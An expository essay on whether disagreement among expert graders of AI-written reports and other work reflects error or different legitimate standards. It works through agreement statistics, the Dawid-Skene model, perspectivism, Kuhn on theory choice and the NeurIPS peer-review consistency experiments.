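# When expert graders disagree: error to average away, or different standards?

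## What does it mean for graders to disagree?

Two experts who grade the same piece of work often give it different grades. One view is that the difference is measurement error, which can be canceled out by averaging enough graders. Another view, called perspectivism, is that competent experts can apply different, defensible standards, and that averaging their grades then hides a real difference between them. A standard is the rule, stated or not, that a grader uses to turn the features of a piece of work into a grade. The dispute is older than AI, but it now matters in practice because AI systems write long reports that have no answer key, and developers ask experts to judge how good they are.

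*An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (Kim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes CoDaS, an AI system that analyses data from wearable devices and writes up the results as a research manuscript. Fifteen experts in medicine, data science and related fields reviewed its output much as a journal's referees would, without knowing which system had produced it. Eight of the reviews were of CoDaS's write-up of one dataset, WEAR-ME, which links wearable data to blood tests. Two reviewers recommended acceptance, three a minor revision and three a major revision. Across all three datasets in the study, reviewers also estimated how much of a CoDaS manuscript they would keep in a revision, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. An outsider can't tell from the tally alone whether the reviewers who wanted a major revision had caught a flaw, expected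 more of a paper than their colleagues did, or were harsher than they would have been on another day.

Grades like these are used to train models and to set the human reference in benchmarks. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared the two research reports in each of 5,651 pairs, and the researchers used the preferences to train a model that writes grading criteria. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI research agents, three annotators graded each of 72 reports from 1 to 10, and the designers used the mean as the human reference. They write that differences among annotators "are reflected in the mean rating". Each grade does affect the mean, but the mean doesn't show how far the grades differ, since 5, 5, 5 and 2, 5, 8 both average 5.

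Safety evaluations, which a company might consult before releasing a chatbot, also use expert grades. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated how chatbots handled simulated conversations about suicide risk. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm" (27.5% of 229 disagreements), so averaging their ratings would give a middle rating that neither clinician chose.

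### The parts of a grade

Statisticians split a grade into a sum:

grade = overall mean + item quality + grader strictness + grader-by-item difference + leftover variation

*Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* applies this model to physicians' decisions about cancer patients, with patients as the items and physicians as the graders. Despite its name, "item quality" measures only how far the graders' shared verdict on an item is above or below the overall mean, and that verdict can be wrong. Strictness is a grader's tendency to score everything low or high. The grader-by-item difference is how much more or less a grader likes a particular item than strictness and quality together would predict. Leftover variation is whatever would change if the same grader graded the same item again.

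Suppose grader A gives three reports 4, 4 and 5, and grader C gives the same reports 2, 2 and 3. The overall mean is 3⅓. The first two reports each average a third of a point below it, and the third averages two thirds of a point above. A is one point lenient on average, and C is one point strict. Adding each report's difference and each grader's difference to the overall mean gives all six grades exactly, so in this example the graders differ only in strictness.

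A second vocabulary for the same parts comes from *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) carries its terms over to radiation oncology. Level noise is the consistent difference between judges, as when one oncologist always outlines a larger target volume than another. Pattern noise is variation in how judges handle particular cases, such as certain tumour subtypes. Occasion noise comes from passing causes like fatigue or time pressure. The two main components add as squares:

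system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise corresponds to strictness in the sum above, and pattern noise to the grader-by-item difference. Occasion noise belongs with the leftover variation. The book's scheme files occasion noise inside pattern noise, but the dispute between error and standards needs the two kept apart, because a preference that a grader would repeat next week is a candidate for a standard and a passing lapse isn't. (The vocabulary also leans to one side. "Noise" means unwanted variation, and whether the variation is unwanted is the very thing in dispute.)

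The usual way of collecting grades, with one grade from each grader for each item, can't separate a difference in standards from error. Suppose C had given the third report a 1 instead of a 3. Strictness can't explain that, since C would now rank last the report that A ranks first. Perhaps C holds a standard on which the report is the worst of the three, or perhaps C skipped a page. The model has a term for each explanation, but there is only one grade from which to estimate both. More data of the same kind don't help. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analyses 14,400 automated essay scores, one for each combination of 300 people, two tasks, six text encoders and four scoring methods. With only one score per combination, the analysis can't separate the highest-order interaction from pure error. In our example, C would have to grade the same report again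 to separate them.

Information about the items can partly solve this problem. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, analysed 239,521 ratings that 12,649 experts had given to published biomedical papers on a three-step scale from "Good" to "Exceptional". In their simplest model, differences in strictness accounted for 26% of the variance in ratings (the average squared distance from the mean), and differences between papers for 18%. With only about 1.2 ratings per paper, they could hardly estimate how each judge departed from the others on each paper, so they condensed tags such as "New Finding" or "Good for Teaching" into six factors and let every judge weight the factors differently. In that model, strictness accounted for 11.5% of the variance, the judge-specific weights for 49.5%, and papers and journals together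 for 7%.

The 49.5% share for judge-specific weights fell to 0.6% when the researchers shuffled the factor scores at random, so a flexible model alone didn't produce it. But the judges chose the tags themselves. Two judges may have described the same paper differently, in which case some of the 49.5% reflects different descriptions rather than different weights. Experts on the platform also pick which papers they recommend, which leaves less room for the papers to differ. The figures come from human-written papers and don't transfer directly to AI output. They do show that strictness, the easiest difference to correct, can account for the smaller part of the difference between graders.

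### Measures of agreement

Most studies of graders report a coefficient rather than this kind of split, and the coefficients differ in what counts as disagreement. The table lists the common ones and their values for A and C. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) gives fuller definitions. ICC stands for intraclass correlation coefficient, and "residual variance" means the grader-by-item differences and the leftover variation combined.

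| Measure | Formula in words | What it counts as disagreement | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Items with identical grades, divided by all items | Any difference, large or small | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | Observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement | Any difference, after a discount for matches that the graders' habits would produce anyway | 0 |
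| Pearson correlation | How closely two graders' grades follow a rising or falling straight line | Departures from a rising line, but not a constant gap | 1 |
| ICC, consistency | Item variance divided by item variance plus residual variance | Differences in how graders order and space the items | 1 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Item variance divided by item, strictness and residual variance | The same differences, and strictness as well | 0.14 |
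| Krippendorff's alpha, interval version | One minus observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance | Squared distance between grades of the same item | −0.36 |

Percent agreement is crude on a scale with many steps. Peer reviewers gave a wholly AI-written workshop paper, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), scores of 6, 7 and 6. Only one of the three possible pairs of reviewers matches, although the gap is between "weak accept" and "accept". A 6 against a 1 would have counted the same. (A weighted version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses.)

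Kappa can mislead in a different way, because it estimates chance agreement from how often each grader uses each category. When nearly everything falls into one category, chance agreement is high, so kappa can be low even if the graders usually agree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether individual points in human-written peer reviews were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of 568 points, but kappa was 0.12. These figures imply chance agreement of about 83%, which is what results when both judges call roughly nine points in ten correct. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*, experts judging pairs of research reports agreed less often, 71.4% of the time, but a version of kappa for several graders was higher, at 0.428. Neither percentage nor kappa is the "real" agreement, and Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance differently, gave 0.81 for the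 568 peer-review points.

The ICC is the measure closest to the sum of parts, because it is a ratio of the variances of those parts. It comes in several versions, and the right one depends on how the grades will be used. According to *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, consistency is enough for ranking items, while a fixed cut-off calls for absolute agreement. A and C agree on which report is best, but with a pass mark of 4, A passes all three and C passes none. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both forms, since a consistency ICC above the absolute-agreement ICC suggests systematic differences between graders. For A and C, the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.14.

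Another choice is whether the ICC describes one grader or the mean of a panel. In a second study, Kim and colleagues asked twelve physicians and physicians-in-training to rate 17 candidate biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease) on seven five-point dimensions. Krippendorff's alpha, which describes a single rater, ran from 0.34 to 0.53, while the consistency ICC, which here describes the mean of all twelve, ran from 0.87 to 0.95. Most of this gap comes from averaging. An ICC of R for a panel of twelve corresponds to R ÷ (12 − 11R) for one grader, which turns 0.87 to 0.95 into about 0.36 to 0.61, close to the alphas. Kim and colleagues explain the gap by saying that clinicians used the scale differently but agreed on the relative standing of the candidates, which can account for only a small part of it. Any one of these clinicians was a fairly unreliable guide even to the ranking.

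A low ICC doesn't necessarily mean that graders' scores are far apart. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts graded AI-written medical analyses, and their overall quality scores differed by 0.67 points on average, yet the single-rating ICC was −0.15. According to the study, the estimate can turn negative in a small sample when the outputs vary little compared with the raters' disagreement. If the reports are all about equally good, even modest differences between graders are large compared with the differences between reports.

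Alpha can also be negative. The interval version measures disagreement as the squared distance between two grades. A and C are two points apart on every report, so the observed disagreement is 4. The expected disagreement is the average squared distance over every possible pair of the six grades (4, 4, 5, 2, 2, 3), regardless of who gave them or to which report. That average is about 2.93, so alpha is 1 − 4 ÷ 2.93, or about −0.36. It is negative because many of those pairs are two grades from the same grader, which are close together, whereas the two grades for any one report always differ by the gap in strictness between A and C.

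If we exchange the two grades for the second report, A gives 4, 2, 5 and C gives 2, 4, 3. Each report still has the same two grades, so alpha is still −0.36, but the correlation falls from 1 to about −0.65. The same alpha can therefore come from two graders who order the reports identically or from two who tend to order them oppositely. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of psychiatrists, links negative alphas to a pattern in which "when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low". The psychiatrists may well have graded this way, but a negative alpha isn't enough to show that they did.

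Even if a study reports repeated grades, a full split of the variance, and both forms of the ICC, these measures can't show whether a dissenting grader made a mistake that the majority should outvote or applied a standard that the others should have applied too. One of the candidates that the twelve clinicians rated was variability in sleep duration as a marker of depression. Eleven scored its validity at 4 or 5. The twelfth gave it a 1 because the questionnaire used to measure depression itself asks about sleep, so part of the association is built in. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the same overlap elsewhere in their paper, and the panel's mean was still 4.17. All of the measures above would treat that 1 the same way if the clinician had entered it by accident.

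## Why treat disagreement as error to be averaged away?

The case for averaging doesn't require knowing which grader is right. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein make this case for many kinds of judgment, from medical diagnoses to restaurant inspections. They argue that scattered judgments are less accurate than they could be, and unfair because a person's result depends on who happened to handle the case.

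Asylum decisions show the unfairness most plainly. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, cites a study of US asylum cases that were assigned to judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the second judge's applicants were more deserving, so an applicant's chances depended heavily on which judge they got. We can object to this without knowing who deserved asylum. The same objection applies if a journal accepts one AI-written manuscript and rejects an equally good one because they went to different reviewers.

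### The error identity

The accuracy argument starts from an identity:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

An error here is a grade minus the correct grade. Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the errors around that average. Suppose the correct grade for a report is 5, and three graders give it 5, 8 and 8. Their errors are 0, 3 and 3, which average 2, so bias² is 4. The errors differ from their average by −2, 1 and 1, and the squares of these differences average 2, so noise² is 2. The squared errors are 0, 9 and 9, which average 6, the sum of bias² and noise². This equality always holds because each error is the bias plus a deviation, and the deviations sum to zero, so the cross terms cancel.

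If we replace all three grades with their mean, 7, the noise disappears and the bias stays at 2, so the mean squared error falls from 6 to 4. It would fall by 2 whatever the bias was, so the argument for averaging holds even when nobody can measure the bias. The squared error of a panel's mean is never larger than the average squared error of its members, though how much extra graders help depends on how independent their errors are.

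But the grader who gave a 5 was exactly right, and after averaging nobody is. Averaging reduces the total squared error because two errors of 3 add up to more than three errors of 2 once they are squared. If we counted plain distances, the total error would be 6 both before and after. Removing noise also helps only if the mean stays where it was. Suppose the three graders talk it over and the one who gave a 5 gives in. Now all three say 8 and there is no noise, but the bias is 3 and the mean squared error has risen from 6 to 9.

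Squared error also penalizes a grade that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. A review in Prospect quotes the book's admission that the consequences of errors "would rarely be symmetrical". The book's example is an elevator manufacturer, for which underestimating the maximum load is costly but overestimating it is catastrophic. Safety grading is similar, since passing a chatbot's dangerous answer is usually worse than failing a harmless one.

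Unlike bias, noise can be measured without knowing the right answer. Kahneman and colleagues compare judgments to shots at a target, whose scatter is visible even from the back, where the bull's-eye isn't. An organisation can therefore run a "noise audit", giving the same case to several interchangeable employees and measuring how far their answers spread. In one audit, which Kahneman discusses with Evan Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, insurance executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but they differed by about 55%. An audit like this would suit AI-written research reports, which have no answer key. However, the back of the target doesn't show what anyone was aiming at, so the spread alone doesn't show whether graders are applying one standard inconsistently or applying different standards.

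### The true score

Classical test theory, the traditional statistical theory of exams, defines the bull's-eye by writing every grade as a sum:

observed grade = true score + error

The true score is the average grade an item would get if graders could grade it repeatedly under the same conditions. Errors therefore average zero by definition, and reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed grades. Averaging is then the obvious choice, because the mean approaches the true score as the number of grades grows.

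The true score needn't be correct, though. If every grader is too impressed by confident prose, a confidently written report has an inflated true score. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from education research. Annotators who equate student engagement with raising hands can agree almost perfectly, yet all miss the students who are engaged but quiet.

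What counts as error also depends on what "the same conditions" allow to vary. If the grader stays the same and only the day changes, each grader has a separate true score for each report, and only day-to-day variation in their scores is error. If the grader can change too, the true score is an average over a pool of graders, and every lasting difference between them is error by definition. Suppose 70% of the pool would always give a report an 8 and 30% would always give it a 4. Its true score is 6.8, a grade nobody in the pool would give. If the pool were split evenly, the same report's true score would be 6.

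### The Dawid and Skene model

A plain average gives a careless grader as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each grader's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers. They had patient records in mind, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and write down different things.

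Their model assumes that every item has one correct category, which is hidden. Each grader has a set of error rates, meaning the probability of giving each answer for each correct category. The estimation then goes in a loop:

1. Guess the correct category of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each grader departs from them. These counts give the error rates.
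3. Use the error rates to recompute how probable each category is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability of a category is proportional to how common the category is, multiplied by the probability that each grader would give the answer they gave if that category were correct. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a small case, which we can recast as passing or failing reports. Suppose that 20% of reports deserve a pass, and that three graders have these habits:

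| Grader | Passes a report that deserves a pass | Passes a report that deserves a fail | Verdict on this report |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 75% | 40% | Pass |
| Q | 65% | 30% | Pass |
| R | 90% | 20% | Fail |

For a pass, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For a fail, it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Dividing each product by their sum gives a probability of 0.11 for a pass and 0.89 for a fail. R's fail outweighs the passes from P and Q because P and Q often pass bad reports and most reports are bad.

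The model does more than a majority vote, because it corrects for graders who are too strict or too lenient and gives no weight to a grader whose answers are unrelated to the correct category. Passonneau and Carpenter applied it to crowd workers who were choosing the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence, with up to 25 workers per sentence. For most sentences, the model assigned a high probability to one sense, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. This is decent evidence that a correct answer can sometimes be recovered despite poor agreement. But the probabilities come from the model itself, which assumes that the word has one correct sense in each sentence.

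Researchers still use the method, including for judgments less factual than word senses. *DAiSEE* (2016), which presents a collection of videos labelled for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, used it to produce what it calls the ground truth. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it for combining labels from several AI models when each may have its own bias.

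Now consider a minority of graders who share a standard. Ten graders each pass or fail the same 100 reports. All ten pass 40 reports and all ten fail another 40. On the last 20, the same three graders always say fail and the other seven say pass. If we start from the majority vote, the model starts with 60 true passes and 40 true fails. By those labels, the seven have made no errors, and the three have failed 20 of the 60 true passes, an error rate of one third. Step 3 changes no labels, because the seven's estimated error rate is zero and so a report they passed can't be a true fail. The loop then stops. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes the usual way of scoring each grader, which is to average the grader's accuracy over the categories. The seven score 1 and the three score 0.83.

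The grades would also fit the opposite story, in which the three are right and the seven are too lenient. That story fits less well only because it has to explain the departures of seven graders instead of three. If the organisers had recruited seven strict graders and three lenient ones, the same 20 reports would have failed. (The minority's standard doesn't vanish entirely, because the error rates show that the three err only towards failing. The model just has no way to describe this except as error.)

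According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the model's key assumption is that graders' answers are independent once we know the correct category. Our three strict graders violate it badly. If each independently failed a third of the 60 true passes, all three would fail the same report in about one case in 27, or roughly two reports. They all failed the same 20. An analyst who checked would notice that the three had something in common, but the loop doesn't include such a check.

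This should worry even someone who is sure there is one right answer. Suppose the 20 disputed reports contain invented citations, and only the three strict graders looked them up. Then those three are right, the other graders all missed the same problem, and the model assigns high confidence to the wrong labels. The lone clinician who gave sleep variability a 1 would look like a poor grader for the same reason.

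A later model, GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* also describes, allows some items to be harder than others, so a split can reflect a difficult item as well as graders' errors, but it still assumes one hidden label per item. Some evidence suggests that splits depend on the item. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. Models trained on the full split of opinion predicted which new pairs would divide people better than models trained on the majority label (a correlation of 0.64 against 0.49). Hard pairs and pairs that people read by different standards would both produce this result, so it doesn't favour either view.

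### What disagreement implies if there is an answer key

Even without probabilities, logic limits how accurate disagreeing graders can be. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, starts from the fact that two experts who disagree can't both be fully correct. The human experts in MT-Bench, a dataset of comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers, agreed about 80% of the time. If two graders disagree on 20% of items, at most one of them is right on each of those items, so their accuracies average 90% at best. Agreement doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy, since two graders can agree on every item and be wrong on all of them.

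Corrada-Emmanuel shows that even the graders' totals carry some information. On 25 MT-Bench comparisons, the dataset's creators preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. The AI judge GPT-4 had totals of 4, 18 and 3. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that even the most favorable answer key would let both graders reach only about 46% accuracy in all three categories at once. That figure looks too low. If the correct totals were 6, 15 and 4, the creators could be right on 5, 10 and 4 of the items in each category, and GPT-4 on 4, 15 and 3. Both would then be at least two-thirds right in every category, and no other key allows more.

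The method is still useful because it shows what believing in a single correct answer implies about the experts' accuracy. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes that anyone who builds an answer key from disagreeing experts should report how accurate those experts could have been if a correct key exists. When that accuracy is implausibly low for competent people, we have a reason to doubt the key as well as the experts. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that we can't tell from the logic alone which doubt is right.

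### Who decides that variation is unwanted?

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define noise as "unwanted variability in judgments that should ideally be identical" (quoted in Econlib). Their argument therefore applies only where we want identical judgments, and perspectivists deny that we always want competent experts to agree.

The error identity can't break the tie, because it needs a correct grade to measure errors from. According to Prospect, the book concedes that the identity "does not apply to evaluative judgments", since these may have no true value. The accuracy argument still applies fully to the factual parts of grading a research report, such as checking whether the citations exist. But how to weigh originality against thoroughness is an evaluative judgment, so for that part of the grade, the case for treating disagreement as error has to rest mostly on fairness.

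Kahneman accepts disagreement on matters of taste. He tells Nesterak that the book is mainly about organisations that want to decide "with one voice", and that nobody should want all film reviewers to be identical. He makes another exception for teams whose members have different expertise and each judge part of a problem. That exception could well cover the fifteen reviewers of CoDaS, who came from medicine, data science and related fields.

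Kahneman concedes less on matters of value. US federal judges worked under mandatory sentencing guidelines from the 1980s until 2005, when the guidelines became advisory. Variation between judges then returned to roughly its old level, and the judges were happier. Kahneman attributes this to judges seeing their own sense of justice as the right measuring instrument. That is very close to saying that each judge has a standard, but he still counts the variation as noise. His co-author Sunstein has found that people's values can vary less than this suggests. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) reports that the outrage one group of six or twelve people felt about certain personal injury cases predicted other groups' outrage well. But group averages can match even when the people within each group differ a lot, as the twelve clinicians did in their ratings.

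Defenders of averaging can reply that institutions often need one answer. An editor has to accept the paper or reject it, and a company has to release the model or hold it back. Different standards are also of little use to someone who is judged by only one of them. A filmgoer can read several reviewers and learn whose taste to trust, while an asylum applicant gets one judge. If a developer sends each AI-written report to whichever of ten graders is free, chance decides which standard is applied, and nobody finds out what the other nine graders would have said. The insurance executives didn't know the 55% spread existed, so they hadn't chosen it for its range of perspectives. When nobody has examined the "diversity" among graders, it usually just means that results depend on who does the grading. People who want to keep it should be able to say what the different standards are and who benefits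 from them.

I think this reply is a good argument against leaving things as they are, but it isn't enough to justify averaging. A written rule that any report with invented citations fails would also treat every report alike. Kahneman himself suggests rules and checklists for simpler judgments, and gives the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. With a rule, someone has to choose the standard and defend it before grading starts, whereas the standard behind an average depends on who happened to be on the panel.

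## Why think experts can rightly hold different standards?

Averaging makes sense if all graders are trying to give the same correct grade, even if they often miss it. Perspectivists think many items have no single correct grade. Their view comes from machine learning, where annotators (people who label texts or images for a dataset) often disagree and researchers usually keep only the majority's label.

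*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) is an early argument for treating disagreement as a signal. Aroyo and Welty asked crowd workers and medical experts what relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. For a sentence linking gadolinium agents to a disease called nephrogenic systemic fibrosis, some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect". The two relations have different definitions, since a cause is sufficient for its effect and a side effect is only possible, but most experts couldn't tell which one the sentence expressed. Two other sentences mentioned antibiotics and typhus. Annotators all agreed on the one that called antibiotics the first-line treatment, but split on the one that described people using DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce. The split reflected a real difference between the sentences.

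Aroyo and Welty also conclude that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", which their examples don't support. It is simply true that the DDT sentence is vague, and the annotators' split is good evidence of it. They also don't treat every label as equally good. They classify a worker as low quality if the worker consistently disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other worker.

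Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, defines human label variation as plausible variation in labels. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold. She treats errors, such as slips of attention, as a separate category, but says that telling them apart from plausible variation is still an open problem.

The name "perspectivism" and its two versions come from Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. Weak perspectivism means collecting many labels for each item and then reducing them to one by vote or discussion. Strong perspectivism means keeping all the labels when training or testing a model. The weak version hardly conflicts with averaging, so the real dispute is over whether to keep the labels separate after collecting them. An earlier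 version of the paper, by Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), lists majority votes weighted by each rater's estimated reliability as a weak method, which is close to what Dawid and Skene do. The boundary between weak and strong is also blurry, since the 2021 text describes copying each training item once per label as the easiest strong method, but its table of methods lists the same technique as weak.

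Cabitza and colleagues support the strong version partly with a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images. They argue that the majority verdict represented the radiologists poorly, because no radiologist agreed with it on more than 89% of the images. But individual mistakes could produce the same pattern. If 13 radiologists each independently got 85% of yes-or-no questions right, their majority would be right more than 99.8% of the time, and each of them would still match it only about 85% of the time. The study's figures therefore fit the averaging view just as well, as do the low kappas, between 0.23 and 0.29, that Basile and colleagues cite from three medical tasks. To defend perspectivism, we need a reason to think that competent people can differ without anyone making a mistake.

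### Ambiguous items, incomplete instructions and different weights

Defensible differences between experts can come from at least three sources. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotator, and each can produce such differences as well as errors.

The item itself can be ambiguous, like the DDT sentence. An AI-written report might say that irregular sleep "predicts" depression. One grader takes this to mean that the two are correlated in the data, and passes it. Another takes it as a claim about who will become depressed later, which the data don't support, and fails it. If the report's wording were clearer, the graders would probably agree.

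Instructions can also leave out something that graders need. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which annotators judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code with the same description. Annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than to say it had the features the code prohibits, apparently because they were thinking about what would happen to the person wearing it. Experts who grade a medical summary without knowing whether it's for specialists or patients similarly have to guess, and their guesses can differ. Adding a sentence to the instructions that names the audience may be enough to fix this.

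Clearer wording won't help if graders understand the item and the task but give different weights to criteria they all accept. Fleisig and colleagues allow for this when they say that reasonable people who fully understand an annotation task can still have different opinions. Suppose graders D and E agree on how accurate and original two reports are, but D gives accuracy 70% of the weight and originality 30%, while E gives them 40% and 60%.

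| | Accuracy | Originality | D's grade | E's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report X | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Report Y | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 7.8 |

D prefers X and E prefers Y, although they agree on every fact about both reports. Their average grades are 7.2 for X and 7.35 for Y. A grader who put 55% of the weight on accuracy would give the same grades. Averaging their grades therefore applies a third standard, which neither D nor E holds and nobody has defended.

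Different weights can't justify every ranking, though. If report Z scores 5 for accuracy and 4 for originality, X scores higher on both, so no weighting of the two criteria would put Z above X. A grader who prefers Z has made a mistake, has scored the reports differently, or cares about something that isn't in the table.

Differences in how graders weigh criteria matter most among experts. Experts can usually resolve an ambiguous phrase or ask what a report is for, and they learn many of the same criteria in training, but they don't learn exactly how much originality makes up for a weak method. This is consistent with the large share of variance that Ward and colleagues traced to judge-specific weights, although part of that share may reflect how the judges described the papers.

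### Shared criteria in science

The best-known argument that experts can share criteria and still rightly disagree is about scientific theories. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), Thomas Kuhn lists five standard criteria for a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (leading to new findings). Kuhn thinks scientists share these criteria, but that two problems prevent the criteria from settling every choice between theories.

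Each criterion is imprecise. Kuhn's example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, with the Sun at the centre. Copernicus's system was simpler in that it needed only one circle per planet to explain in outline why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, while Ptolemy's needed two. But calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, so by that measure neither was simpler.

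The criteria can also conflict. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, while one kind of simplicity favoured Copernicus. Ptolemy's system was consistent with the physics of the time, which explained falling stones by assuming a central, stationary Earth. Accuracy didn't settle the choice, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate until Kepler revised it decades later. Kuhn concludes that the criteria work as values that influence a choice rather than as rules that determine it. Two astronomers could therefore accept all five criteria, know the same facts and still choose different theories.

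Philosophers of science disagree in the same way about what makes a theory good. According to *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, almost all of them prefer theories that are more accurate, broader and simpler, but they weigh these virtues differently. Ernst Mach highly valued economy of thought, inductivists care most about accuracy, and Karl Popper repeatedly stressed content.

Kuhn also thinks this variety is good for science. If all scientists applied the same formula, they would all change theories at the same moment. But some scientists need to develop a new theory before the evidence for it is strong, and others need to keep working on the old one in case the new one fails. Scientists who weigh the criteria differently spread the risk, but only while they act on their different standards. If everyone acted on the average of their verdicts instead, the whole community would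 back the same theory.

Carole Lee applies Kuhn's argument to peer review in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012). She argues that some disagreement between reviewers is appropriate, whereas researchers who study peer review with the statistics of psychological testing tend to treat low agreement as a serious failing. Editors may choose reviewers for their different expertise, in which case we shouldn't expect the same verdict from a statistician and a specialist in the disease being studied. Lee also argues, drawing more on Kuhn, that reviewers within one discipline can reasonably differ over how to interpret and apply criteria such as novelty and significance. Kuhn's argument can apply here even when the field isn't going through a scientific revolution.

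Lee doesn't claim that most disagreement between reviewers is of this kind. She says that until someone works out how much of it is, we can't tell from low reliability how much of the disagreement is reasonable and how much is arbitrary. That seems right, so neither a low ICC nor Kuhn's argument settles whether reviewers are careful.

### The NeurIPS experiments

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, divided the reviewers into two independent committees and sent about a tenth of the submissions to both. In all, 166 papers went through both committees.

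| | Committee 2 accepted | Committee 2 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 1 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. This is more disagreement than it sounds, because most submissions were rejected and the committees would often have agreed by chance. If they had accepted the same numbers of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 64, which gives a kappa of 0.33. Committee 2 rejected half of the 44 papers that committee 1 accepted. The decisions were clearly better than random, but for strong candidates, acceptance still depended heavily on luck.

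Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues ran a larger version in 2021, again with about a tenth of the submissions, or nearly 900 papers. The two committees disagreed on 23% of them. Beygelzimer and colleagues estimate that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference repeated its review process, much as in 2014, and that accepting fewer papers would make the results more arbitrary.

People who see disagreement as error can point out that half the list of accepted papers seems to depend on chance. Perspectivists can reply that a paper that is weak on every criterion fails however reviewers weigh the criteria, while a paper that is original but less rigorous passes with some reviewers and fails with others. This would explain why the committees agreed on so many rejections and so few acceptances. But a single scale of quality with random errors would also explain it, because both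 committees would reject papers far below the cut-off and might disagree about papers near it.

In a 2021 reanalysis, Cortes and Lawrence divided the 2014 scores into a part that reviewers shared, each reviewer's general strictness and a remainder. They attributed about half of the variation in quality scores to the remainder, which they call subjective. But the remainder includes everything particular to one reviewer's view of one paper, whether that reviewer cares unusually strongly about theory or misread a proof. No reviewer scored the same paper twice, so the data can't separate different standards from mistakes.

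Cortes and Lawrence also compared the reviewers' scores with the papers' later citations. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but did find one among rejected papers. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. I'd be careful with this result, because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which makes a correlation harder to find. Citations are also only one measure of a paper's worth, so a reviewer who cared about rigor could judge papers well and still fail to predict their citations.

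Even if every reviewer at NeurIPS had a defensible standard, the results would be unfair in the same way as the asylum decisions, because the standard applied to each paper would depend on chance.

### Can the same evidence support different conclusions?

So far the graders have agreed on the facts and weighed them differently. Experts can also disagree about the facts, for example about whether a report's evidence supports its conclusion. Epistemologists have long disputed whether both sides of such a disagreement can be rational. According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence supports only one rational attitude to any claim. Permissivists say that some bodies of evidence allow more than one.

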